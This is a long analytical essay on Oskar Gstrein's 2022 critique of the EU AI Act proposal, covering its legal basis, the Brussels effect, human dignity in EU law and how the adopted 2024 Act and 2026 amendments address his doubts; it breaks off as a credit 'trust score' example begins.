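# Oskar Gstrein's 2022 critique of the EU AI Act: the Brussels effect versus human dignity

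## What must a reader know about the 2021 proposal, the Brussels effect and human dignity?

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide law on artificial intelligence. Eighteen months later the legal scholar Oskar J. Gstrein examined the draft in *European AI Regulation*, an article in the *Zeitschrift für Europarechtliche Studien*, a journal of European law. Gstrein (2022) asked whether the EU had put standard-setting and worldwide influence ahead of human dignity and human rights.

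Gstrein works at Campus Fryslân, an interdisciplinary faculty of the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, where he was an assistant professor when he wrote the article. According to the University of Groningen's *prof. dr. O.J. (Oskar Josef) Gstrein*, a staff profile of September 2026, he has a background in law and philosophy and now holds a chair in data governance and digital autonomy. In an earlier version of that profile, *O.J. (Oskar Josef) Gstrein, Dr*, he described his academic work as dedicated to "Human Dignity in the Digital Age".

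Gstrein was writing in autumn 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, were negotiating over the text in parallel. Nobody expected them to leave the Commission's wording unchanged. The two institutions adopted the law in 2024.

### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission began preparing in 2018, when it set up an expert group that later wrote voluntary ethical guidelines for "trustworthy AI". With the 2021 proposal, it moved to binding law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which introduces the draft, grounds the proposal in "EU values and fundamental rights". It also presents the proposal as supporting the aim of making the Union a global leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. The formal objectives included respect for existing law on fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors,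 better enforcement, and a single market for lawful AI.

The draft ran to 85 articles and nine annexes. It defined an AI system very broadly, as software that is built with any of the techniques listed in an annex and that produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Its requirements depended mainly on how a system was used, and the Commission sorted uses into four levels of risk.

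The proposal put a short list of bans at the top. The first two covered systems that use subliminal techniques, or exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group, in ways that cause physical or psychological harm. The third covered social scoring, in which public authorities rate people by their behaviour. The last banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition in a railway station, but with wide exceptions. Police could still use such systems to search for particular victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Each member state would decide whether to permit these uses, and police would need prior authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, except in an emergency.

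Most of the draft concerned the next level down, the high-risk systems. A system could fall into this class because it was part of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a machine or a medical device. It could also fall there because of its purpose. An annex listed eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services, including credit
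- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The proposal placed lighter demands on the remaining risk levels. It required transparency for limited-risk systems such as chatbots, so that people would know they were dealing with a machine, and imposed no new duties on spam filters or most video games. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that 5–15% of the EU AI market would be classed as high-risk.

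The Commission borrowed its method for regulating these high-risk systems from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's product-safety system for goods like lifts and toys. Under that framework, the law states in general terms what a product must achieve. European standards bodies then write detailed technical standards at the Commission's request, and a product that meets these harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. The maker carries out or commissions a conformity assessment, puts the CE mark on the product and may then sell it in every member state. Authorities check products after they go on the market.

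Under the 2021 proposal, a company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have been a "provider". It would have had to run a risk-management system, examine its training data for possible biases, write technical documentation, and make sure that the software logged its own operation and that a human could oversee it. The software would also have had to meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling it, the provider would have had to assess whether it met all these requirements, in most cases without an outside assessor. An employer that bought the software, called a "user" in the proposal and a "deployer" in the later law, would have had far fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions and keep the logs.

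Under the proposal, a company that broke a ban or the rules on data could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Most other breaches carried fines of up to €20 million or 4%. National authorities would enforce the law, and a new European Artificial Intelligence Board, chaired by the Commission, would coordinate them.

### Why the legal basis matters

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Each law must name the treaty articles it is based on, and the 2021 proposal named two.

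Article 114 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU) lets Parliament and Council align national laws when the aim is "the establishment and functioning of the internal market". For AI, the reasoning is that software cannot move freely between 27 states if each sets different rules for it. Legislators who use the article can also pursue aims other than trade. The article's third paragraph requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection in proposals that concern health, safety, the environment or consumers. Fundamental rights are not on that list, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds its legislators whichever article they use.

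Article 16 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* begins with an individual right, everyone's right to the protection of their personal data. It then empowers Parliament and the Council to write rules on processing such data and requires independent authorities to supervise compliance. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, is based on this article.

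The 2021 proposal had more than one legal basis, and some national delegations asked whether its rules affecting the police belonged under a market provision. The Council's lawyers answered in the Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2022). They wrote that the choice of legal basis must rest on objective factors that a court can review, namely the law's aim and content. An institution's own belief about the law's purpose is not decisive. A law with one main purpose takes one legal basis, and two are allowed only in exceptional cases, where the law pursues several aims that are inseparable and equally important.

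On that test, the lawyers found that Article 114 was a sufficient legal basis for nearly all of the draft, which they described as a "product safety framework" that followed "an internal market logic". Article 16 was needed only for the restrictions on live biometric identification by police, because only those provisions directly regulated how an authority may process personal data. The lawyers thought a market basis still left room for other concerns, and cited a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted stricter firearms rules as internal-market law even though the legislators were responding to terrorism. A later paper, *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025), goes further and argues that Article 114 now serves to build a "common regulated market", with the protection of rights as part of its design.

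The choice of treaty article has practical effects. Because the biometric rules rested on Article 16, special protocols for Ireland and Denmark could exempt their police from them. The rest was product law, so the draft left it to national law whether police may use a high-risk system that is lawfully on the market. Article 114 also limits what a single state can do once common rules exist. A government can keep a stricter national rule only on certain public-interest grounds, and must notify the Commission, which can reject the rule. To introduce a new stricter rule, a government must show new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to its own country.

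### The Brussels effect and the example of the GDPR

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to regulate world markets single-handedly. The EU sets rules for its own market, and companies also follow them abroad because it suits them, so the EU does not have to persuade or threaten anyone.

Bradford's theory, as Gstrein reports it, has five conditions. The first is market size, because the market must be too valuable to abandon. The second is regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and powers to write workable rules and enforce them. Third, the standards must be stringent, since a company that already meets stricter rules elsewhere has no reason to change. Fourth, the targets of regulation must be inelastic, meaning unable to move out of reach. Consumers in Europe mostly stay where they are, whereas an investor can move capital abroad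 to escape a rule. The fifth condition is non-divisibility, which means that making one version for Europe and another for everyone else must cost a company more than selling the European version everywhere.

For AI, the last condition depends a good deal on the product. Siegmann and Anderljung describe "early forking", in which a developer has to change a basic feature early on and maintain two technology stacks from then on. Keeping two versions costs next to nothing if the European rule affects only an on-screen label, but a single version for the world may well be cheaper if the rule affects the training data.

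A *de facto* Brussels effect occurs when companies voluntarily apply EU rules to their business elsewhere. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, names the American AI developer Anthropic as an example. Bradford explains such decisions mainly by cost, but companies can have other motives, such as customers abroad seeing compliance with EU law as a sign of quality. A *de jure* effect occurs when other states write similar rules into their own law. They may do this because they think the European model is good, because they trade heavily with the EU, or because their exporters already comply and want competitors at home to do the same.

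Greenleaf complains that people use the term "Brussels effect" loosely, and he distinguishes it from two other ways EU rules reach beyond the Union. Some EU laws apply directly to companies outside the Union whose actions have effects inside it, so those companies must comply. EU standards can also enter international agreements and technical norms, and reach national law through them.

The GDPR did nearly all of this. It applies to many companies outside Europe, it restricts the transfer of personal data to countries whose protection the Commission has not found adequate, and legislators elsewhere have copied it. Gstrein cites Greenleaf's count of 157 countries with data privacy laws in 2022, most of which follow the European pattern of one general law for all sectors. The count includes the EU's own members and many laws older than the GDPR, so it does not measure how far the GDPR's influence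 has spread. Greenleaf attributes the copying to legislators' choices rather than to the market mechanism at the centre of Bradford's theory.

Still, European politicians hoped to repeat this success. Siegmann and Anderljung recall that in 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel both called for a GDPR for AI. When the Commission presented its draft, its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager said that the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". She added in the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) that by setting the standards, the EU could "pave the way to ethical technology worldwide" and remain competitive.

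### Human dignity in EU law

The Charter of Fundamental Rights begins with dignity in Article 1: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The wording closely follows the opening of Germany's 1949 constitution.

Article 1 of the Charter is two sentences long and gives judges little guidance, so the drafters added official explanations. These are a recognised aid to interpretation, though not law themselves. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) prints them beside the article on its page *Article 1*. They describe dignity as both "a fundamental right in itself" and "the real basis of fundamental rights". It follows that nobody may use a Charter right to harm another person's dignity. The law can restrict most rights for good reasons, but even then it must respect dignity, because dignity is part of the substance of every right.

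National constitutions apply the idea of dignity to more specific matters. Italy's forbids private enterprise that damages human dignity. Portugal's requires safeguards against obtaining or using information about people in ways contrary to their dignity, which resembles the concerns of modern data law.

The best-known case in which dignity prevailed over a market freedom concerned a laser-shooting game. In 1994 a German company called Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser devices shaped like sub-machine guns at sensors, some of them on other players' jackets. The Bonn police authority prohibited games of "playing at killing" people and threatened a fine of 10,000 marks for each game. Omega challenged the ban in court. A British company supplied its equipment and lawfully marketed the same game in the United Kingdom, so Omega argued that the ban infringed the freedom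 to provide services across borders.

According to the judgment reproduced in Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law*, the German courts held that the game offended against human dignity because it could awaken or strengthen in the shooter an attitude that denies other people's right to respect. They did not claim that it degraded the players who were shot at. It made no difference that all the players had come voluntarily, because nobody could waive such a basic principle for the sake of entertainment.

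Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed such a ban. In October 2004 the Court ruled that it did. The ban restricted the freedom to provide services, but a state may restrict that freedom on grounds of public policy when a real and serious danger threatens one of society's fundamental interests, and only as far as necessary. The judges held that protecting dignity is a legitimate aim because respect for dignity is a general principle of EU law. They also found the ban proportionate, since it covered only the variant with human targets. The most important point for later cases, summarized in the Court's *Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany* (2004), is that Germany's idea of how to protect dignity did not have to be one that all member states shared.

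*Omega* establishes that human dignity can outweigh a market freedom. It is a much weaker guide to what the EU's own legislators must do to respect dignity, because the Court was reviewing a national ban and largely accepted the German courts' interpretation of dignity.

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what human dignity means. One tradition, which goes back to Immanuel Kant and has shaped German constitutional law, holds that dignity forbids treating a person merely as a means to somebody else's end. On this reading, a person whom a machine sorts and rejects without any chance to be heard might have a complaint even if the decision was accurate. The Charter's explanations support a different emphasis, in which dignity is the basis of other rights. A court that understands dignity this way would probably decide the same complaint under privacy, non-discrimination or the right to an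 effective remedy, and cite dignity only in support.

Sceptics think the word "dignity" is too vague to decide anything, and *Omega* gives them some support because the same game was considered an affront to human dignity in Bonn but was lawful in Britain. Schouppe, in *The Notion of Human Dignity According to the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, accepts that lawyers use the term in many changing ways but defends an innate core that none of those uses can fully capture.

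## What does Gstrein argue, and does the argument hold?

Gstrein asks whether the EU chose to emphasise influence, "therefore de-prioritising" dignity and human rights. The word "therefore" implies a causal link, but the EU might have both wanted worldwide influence and drafted a law that protects rights poorly, without the one having caused the other.

### The argument in five steps

Most of the article describes the draft and its political setting. Gstrein does not number his premises, but they form a chain:

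1. The EU had treated data protection as a matter of fundamental rights since the early 2000s, and its expert group had worked on AI ethics since 2018. Many observers therefore expected a law centred on human rights.
2. The Commission instead proposed a law about harmonisation, risk management and transparency, which rests mainly on Article 114.
3. The EU has economic reasons to regulate AI, and to do so early. It depends on foreign technology, wants to attract investment, and hopes that the Brussels effect will work again as it did for the GDPR.
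4. The draft's safeguards for rights look weak.
5. The EU may therefore have given rights a lower priority than influence.

Seven doubts about the draft support the claim that its safeguards are weak:

- **Manipulation:** the bans are so vague that the Court of Justice may need years to settle what they mean.
- **Social scoring:** credit scoring stays lawful as a high-risk use and could grow into a wider rating of citizens.
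- **Facial recognition:** the exceptions for police would leave the equipment permanently in airports, metro stations and stadiums.
- **Self-assessment:** providers mostly judge their own systems, against standards that technical bodies write.
- **Enforcement:** the new authorities would overlap with data protection regulators that already lack money.
- **Delegation:** the Commission would chair the new AI board, and annexes that are easy to amend would define key concepts.
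- **National security:** the law could not reach it, or the military use of AI.

Gstrein does not assert the conclusion. He writes that a simple yes or no is impossible, partly because Parliament and the Council were still negotiating and partly because the draft draws on many traditions of EU law, "potentially too many". The draft combines product standards, bans inspired by human rights, risk management, and "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies can try out risky systems under supervision.

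Gstrein thinks it highly unlikely that the final AI Act will be flawless, and he expects it to have less influence than the GDPR. He still expects it to become a "globally relevant point of departure" for AI, because he sees no other power that is able and willing to regulate the whole field and has a constitutional order committed to human rights. He also thought the negotiations might finish in the second half of 2023.

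Gstrein gives little support for the comparison with the GDPR. He describes rival projects in the US Congress, in China and at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, but he doesn't explain why they would limit the AI Act's influence.

### Expectations and the market legal basis

Gstrein says the proposal surprised many observers and experts, but he names none of them. There had been earlier signs that rights would not come first. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal analysis Gstrein relies on most to criticise the draft, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recall that members of the Commission's expert group complained of industry pressure. The group had dropped the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. The Commission's later policy paper on AI included a moratorium on facial recognition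 in a leaked version but not in the published one.

The same thing happened to the draft law. A version leaked before publication required providers of high-risk systems to specify measures ensuring that the people overseeing a system could ignore its output without fear of negative consequences, and it required users to follow those measures. The published proposal let users decide how to organise oversight. These are better examples of rights losing priority than most of those Gstrein cites, although neither he nor Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius connect them with a wish to influence other countries. In the expert group's case, the explanation on record is industry pressure.

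Gstrein's emphasis on Article 114 is harder to justify, because EU legislators have long used this market provision to pass protective laws. Two disputes over tobacco advertising show the limits on using it this way.

A 1998 EU directive banned all forms of tobacco advertising and sponsorship, with narrow exceptions, under what is now Article 114. Germany argued that this was health policy, not market law. The European Court of Justice annulled the directive in October 2000 (*The Court annuls the directive on the advertising and sponsorship of tobacco*, 2000). It held that the article does not confer "a general power to regulate the internal market" (text of the judgment, CVCE archive). A law based on the article must genuinely aim to improve how the market works. Differences between national rules and an abstract risk to trade are not enough, though legislators may act to prevent future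 obstacles to trade if these are likely.

The judges' next point counts against Gstrein. If a law meets those conditions, legislators may use the market provision even when public health is "a decisive factor in the choices to be made". A partial ban covering, for example, magazines, newspapers and sports events would have been lawful, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Annulment of the Tobacco Advertising Directive*. The EU passed a narrower directive in 2003. Germany challenged the legal basis again and lost in December 2006, as Weißenborn reports in *Tobacco Advertising Ban* (2007). So a market law can contain outright bans meant mainly to protect people.

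The analogy with AI is imperfect, since Article 114(3) calls for a high level of protection for health but does not mention fundamental rights. Gstrein has a stronger defence in a part of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's analysis that he does not use, on how Article 114 limits stricter national rules. On its face, the draft harmonised the rules for all AI systems, under a definition that captured some features of most software, yet it placed duties mainly on the high-risk ones. National governments might therefore have lost the power to regulate the rest, with no EU rules to replace theirs. On the estimate that 5–15% of the market would count as high-risk, this could affect most AI systems.

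French law, for example, requires public bodies to be transparent about their algorithms. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought France might have to stop applying those rules to systems outside the high-risk class. In *Philip Morris* (2016), the Court of Justice let states go further than an EU directive on tobacco packaging, but it relied on wording that limited the directive to "certain aspects" of the subject. The AI draft had no such general wording. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the effect on national rules about the use of AI unclear, so losing those rules was only a risk. This risk is still a better argument than the mere presence of Article 114, because it shows how a market law could reduce people's existing protection.

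### The evidence for an export motive

Gstrein writes that the EU "will hope" for another Brussels effect, and cites only Bradford's description of the theory there. The economic aims he quotes from the proposal concern legal certainty, investment and a single market within Europe. None of them requires anyone outside Europe to adopt the rules.

Gstrein's main source on political ambition is a European Parliament press release of 3 May 2022. According to the title in his footnote, members want the EU to be "a global standard-setter", but in his text he cites the release instead on the benefits of AI, the risks to privacy, and Europe's lag in the technology race.

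The press release, which IEU Monitoring (2022) reproduces, announced the final recommendations of a special committee on AI. Parliament adopted them by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. This was an own-initiative report, which states Parliament's views but has no legal force. Two other committees were still preparing Parliament's negotiating position on the AI Act, and the report would only "feed into" their work. It also came more than a year after the Commission had published its draft, so it can't explain why the Commission designed the law as it did.

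The resolution also treats influence and rights as compatible. The European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), an official summary, says that common global rules should promote human-centred AI "in full respect of fundamental rights". It favours working with like-minded democracies on international standards, whereas Bradford describes a unilateral method. Brando Benifei, who negotiated on AI for the Socialists and Democrats, called in the same summary for respect for human dignity and European leadership on global standards. Renew Europe (2022), the liberal group, had argued in March that if the EU failed to set standards based on its own ethical and democratic values, others would set them.

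Gstrein could have made a better case. The Commission's own statements at the launch of the draft, including Vestager's talk of "new global norms", come from the right time and the right institution. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* reports that EU lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the law quickly, alongside the core goal of protecting consumers. Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that Axel Voss, lead author of the May 2022 resolution, warned during the debate on it that without leadership Europeans would accept the status of "digital colonies".

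These sources make the motive credible. They also suggest one way it could harm rights, since legislators who want to be first may rush. In his abstract, Gstrein asks whether the EU might be hastily adopting an inadequate law for a technology society doesn't yet understand. But he expected the negotiations to last until late 2023, more than two years after the proposal, and he doesn't identify any safeguard that legislators dropped to save time.

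### How much the weak safeguards prove

Some of Gstrein's seven doubts are weak evidence of the EU's priorities. As he acknowledges, the treaties leave national security to the member states, so the drafters could not have brought it into the law. Data protection authorities do lack money, and in the figures he quotes for 2021, 22 of them called their budgets insufficient. But these authorities enforce the GDPR, so a rights-based law has the same problem. He concedes that delegating powers to the Commission can make policy more flexible and consistent. Under the draft, the Commission could have used those powers to extend protection by adding new uses to the eight high-risk areas, unless Parliament or the Council objected.

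Gstrein's point about social scoring is plausible for private companies, which the ban did not cover, but weaker for the state. He imagines a Chinese-style score that combines financial transactions with people's use of online government services. The draft would probably have prohibited a public authority from using such a score to treat people badly in an unrelated context. But as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, nobody could say where one context ends. Credit card records and welfare payments both involve money, so a government could argue that they belong together.

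Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius make a more damaging criticism of the bans on manipulation than Gstrein does. He objects that the bans are vague, but a court could clarify them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that they are too narrow, because the draft required both an intention to distort someone's behaviour and a likelihood of physical or psychological harm to an individual. A vendor can deny the intention, and harm that builds up slowly is difficult to prove. The Commission's own example of manipulation was an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers work for longer than is safe.

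The doubt about self-assessment is the strongest. The Commission planned to have two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. Companies could in theory ignore the standards and interpret the law for themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and safer. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore conclude that standardisation is "where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". CEN and CENELEC had no experience of fundamental rights, consumer groups lack the resources to take part in their work, and Parliament has no binding veto over their standards.

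The draft Act would rarely have required outside checks. Apart from products that already needed an outside assessor, such as medical devices, it required one only for remote biometric identification, and only until a harmonised standard existed. The Commission hoped to have the standards ready before the law applied, in which case assessors of biometric systems might never have had any work under the Act.

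Gstrein reports the criticism of standards and self-assessment but leaves out what Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius say about the people AI systems affect, although it is the plainest contrast with the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a person can complain to a regulator and take the regulator to court. The draft AI Act gave a rejected job applicant no comparable right to complain and no right to sue the provider or the employer for breaking it. The applicant also could not challenge a regulator's decisions, although companies with duties under the draft could.

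### What the word "dignity" adds

Gstrein never defines human dignity or discusses Article 1 of the Charter. The word "dignity" appears in the heading "The 'Brussels Effect' versus Human Dignity?" but not in the two pages under it. Elsewhere it appears next to "human rights" or "broad social welfare", or as the ultimate purpose of making AI safe. Replacing it with "human rights" throughout the article would not change any of his arguments.

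The omission matters because the Kantian view of dignity could have supported a separate objection, even to accurate systems. That objection applies to the draft's provision on human oversight. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that in data protection law, human oversight of automated decisions typically relates to human dignity. The draft instead required oversight to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the user only had to follow the provider's instructions about it. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a human official, reducing risk may be a reason to remove the official, but someone who believes that people are entitled to have a human consider their case would still object.

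Gstrein and Zwitter (2021) supply some of what is missing in *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR*, where they describe dignity as the root of modern human rights law and cite Article 1 of the Charter. They treat it as a norm that people from any legal system can come to share through discussion. In the 2022 article, Gstrein also welcomes assessments that look beyond individual rights to moral questions and effects on groups. He may be using "dignity" to mean the harms that a list of individual rights does not capture. That would be reasonable, but he would have to say which harms they are and which provisions of the draft fail to address them.

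### Why influence should cost rights anything

The GDPR is the most serious problem for the "versus" in Gstrein's title. He presents it as both a law about fundamental rights and the EU's great success abroad, so his own leading example combines protection of rights with international influence. Bradford's theory makes a conflict even less likely. It requires strict standards, so a government that wants companies to apply its rules worldwide has a reason to make them demanding. Gstrein also counts the EU's constitutional commitment to human rights among the reasons he expects other countries to take the AI Act as a starting point.

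Gstrein and Zwitter raised a similar problem in 2021 when they asked whether the GDPR's reach beyond Europe promotes "European values or power". They call the Brussels effect a power-based approach because it works through economic scale and political influence. A value-based strategy would seek the free consent of other states, for example through the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which countries outside Europe can join.

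In one of their cases, the Commission's decision to allow free transfers of personal data to Japan was part of a larger package with a trade agreement. They doubt that the EU applies its values consistently when it negotiates this way. However, they define power broadly, to include the GDPR's direct application to foreign companies and its restrictions on data transfers as well as the voluntary compliance that Bradford describes. They also admit that treating power and values as mutually exclusive "falls short of the complex reality of internet governance".

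Their article contains the best answer to the objection based on the GDPR. They argue that the GDPR's attention to rights was "not a given". It came from more than fifty years of work on data protection, beginning with a law in the German state of Hesse in 1970. Market power then helped to spread the result, and it could spread worse rules if the EU's political priorities changed. AI law had no comparable history in 2021. The GDPR therefore shows that a law can protect rights and also spread abroad, but it doesn't guarantee that the next law will do both.

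This answer still does not explain why pursuing influence would make a law worse. Gstrein's material supports the explanation, which he never states, that product safety methods are easy to export but poor at judging rights. For example, the provider of software that ranks job applicants can write the technical documentation, test error rates and build in a logging function once, then sell the same product in every country. But whether an employer treats an applicant unjustly depends on how the employer uses the ranking, what the applicant can find out, and who will hear a complaint. The provider can't settle any of this before the sale. A legislator who wants rules to spread abroad with products will therefore prefer requirements that a company can check in advance, and may neglect complaints and remedies. Almada and Radu develop a related argument in *Brussels Side-Effect*.

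This explanation has two problems. First, the Commission may simply have used a familiar approach, without thinking of foreign markets. The EU has regulated product safety this way since 1985, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on marketing products. Second, the explanation fits the *de facto* effect better than the *de jure* one. A company can follow European documentation rules for its customers in Brazil, but it cannot give them a regulator or a court, as Brazil's legislators can. Many countries that followed the European model of data protection also copied its individual rights.

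The draft's treatment of facial recognition shows a more direct gap between European values at home and European business abroad. The draft banned both the sale and use of systems for manipulation and social scoring, but for live biometric identification it banned only use by police. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that a European company could therefore have sold foreign police a system that would be illegal to use in the EU, unless export controls on sensitive technology prevented it. They cite a French company's sale of facial recognition to the Shanghai police as an example of the trade that the draft did not ban.

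## Do the adopted Act and its 2026 amendments answer his doubts about rights?

Gstrein guessed in 2022 that the negotiations might finish in the second half of 2023, and he was right. European Sources Online, an information service on EU affairs, dates Parliament's negotiating position to 14 June 2023 and its informal deal with the Council to 9 December. Parliament approved the compromise in March 2024, and the Council did so in May. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

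The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them. Parliament and the Council agreed, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have applied.

The adopted Act answers several of Gstrein's doubts, at least on paper, but hardly touches the strongest one, about self-assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each recent change in the text of the Act, which makes it possible to compare the three versions point by point:

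| Issue | 2021 proposal | AI Act of 2024 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ban requires intent, and physical or psychological harm | Effect is enough without intent; harm must be "significant" (Article 5(1)(a) and (b)) | Same |
| Social scoring | Ban covers public authorities only | Ban covers companies too (Article 5(1)(c)) | Same |
| Live facial recognition by police | Ban with wide exceptions | Exceptions remain, with stricter conditions (Article 5(1)(h) and 5(2) to (7)) | Same |
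| Self-assessment | The rule for nearly all listed uses | Still the rule (Article 43), plus a new exemption (Article 6(3)) | Same, but duties start later |
| Rights impact assessment | None | Duty for some deployers (Article 27) | Deployers can reuse their data protection assessments |
| Affected people | No right to complain or to an explanation | Both rights (Articles 85 and 86) | Same |
| Enforcement | National authorities | National authorities, with a duty on states to fund them adequately (Article 70) | The Commission's AI Office takes over some systems (Article 75) |
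| Delegation | Commission chairs the AI Board and can amend annexes | A member state's representative chairs the Board (Article 65); Commission can still amend annexes | Commission can also limit duplicate duties for AI in products (Article 2(13)) |
| National security | Text excludes military uses; treaties reserve national security to the states | Text excludes both, even for private contractors (Article 2(3)) | Same |
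| Maximum fines | €30 million or 6% of turnover; €20 million or 4% for most other breaches | €35 million or 7% for the bans; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches (Article 99) | Same, with lower limits for some mid-sized companies |

### Purpose and legal basis

Article 1 puts the internal market first among the Act's aims, which are to improve how that market works and to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 8, one of the numbered paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons, still includes the aim of being a global leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI.

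The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) still rests on Articles 114 and 16 TFEU. According to recital 3, Article 16 supports only three sets of rules, all for law enforcement: those on remote biometric identification, assessing the risk that individuals pose, and sorting people into categories by their biometric data. The Council's lawyers had needed Article 16 only for the first. Everything else, including the new rights for individuals, rests on Article 114, the market provision. Protection grew considerably between 2021 and 2024 although the legal basis barely changed, which suggests that Gstrein was wrong to read so much into that basis.

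The concern about stricter national rules was better founded. Under recital 1, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. The Act authorises some stricter rules, such as those that protect workers (Article 2(11)) or limit remote biometric identification (Article 5(5)). Recital 9 also leaves room for national laws that pursue legitimate aims other than the Act's. France's transparency rules for public algorithms have an aim close to the Act's, so it is hard to say whether recital 9 covers them.

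### A longer list of bans

The Act's bans on manipulation no longer require proof that anyone intended to distort a person's behaviour. The effect is enough, although the techniques must still be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities now also protects people in a difficult social or economic situation. Harm that builds up slowly remains hard to prove, because it must be significant and the system must cause it or be reasonably likely to.

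The legislators also added four bans that the proposal did not contain:

- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or from CCTV
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits

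On live facial recognition, the hardest point, the legislators kept the exceptions to the ban but made them more difficult to use. Police may use it to look for a suspect only if the crime falls into one of 16 listed categories and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the draft. They may use it only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance and limit it in time, place and the people it targets. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and notify the data protection authority of each use.

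These conditions govern each use of the system, but they don't prevent a city from installing suitable cameras in every metro station and leaving them there, which was Gstrein's objection. The Act classes searching recorded footage for a face as high-risk but doesn't ban it. It still bans only police use of live systems, not their sale, so the gap Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed in the draft remains.

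### Who checks a high-risk system

Article 43 keeps self-assessment for seven of the eight high-risk areas, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and most police uses. As in the draft, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and even their providers can avoid one by fully applying harmonised standards. The Commission can later require outside checks in the other areas. Only under narrow conditions can it also write its own specifications if the standards do too little for fundamental rights.

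Article 6(3) also lets providers decide whether a system in a high-risk area is exempt from the duties. It is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider documents its reasons and registers the system in a public EU database, but an authority sees those reasons only if it asks for them. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption would rarely cover software that ranks job applicants, though it would cover a tool that sorts their letters by date.

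The adopted Act also raised the maximum fine for breaking a ban from the draft's 6% of worldwide turnover to 7%. But it halved the maximum for breaking the rules on data, which the draft had also set at 6%. A provider that fails to examine its training data for bias now faces a fine of up to 3%.

### What an affected person can do

A job applicant ranked last by an AI system is better protected under the Act than under the draft. The employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the supervisory authority.

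The right to complain is weak, however. The authority must take a complaint into account in its work and follow its own procedures, but Article 85 does not oblige it to decide the case. The article also does not let the applicant take the authority to court, as the GDPR would. Article 110 allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions for breaches of the Act, which may help borrowers more than job applicants. Someone who objects on Kantian grounds to being judged by a machine gets an explanation, but no right under the Act to have a human reconsider the case. The GDPR gives that right only against some fully automated decisions.

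Article 27 comes closest to what Gstrein asked for in 2022, when he welcomed assessments that look beyond individual rights. Before using a high-risk system, certain deployers must describe which people and groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how humans will oversee it and what they will do if things go wrong. They must send the results to the authority, but they don't need its approval. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt, although AI used for hiring is on the high-risk list.

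### A trust score under the three texts

Gstrein worried that credit scoring could grow into a wider rating of citizens. Suppose a company calculates a "trust score" from two years of a person's card payments and sells it to banks, landlords and dating sites.

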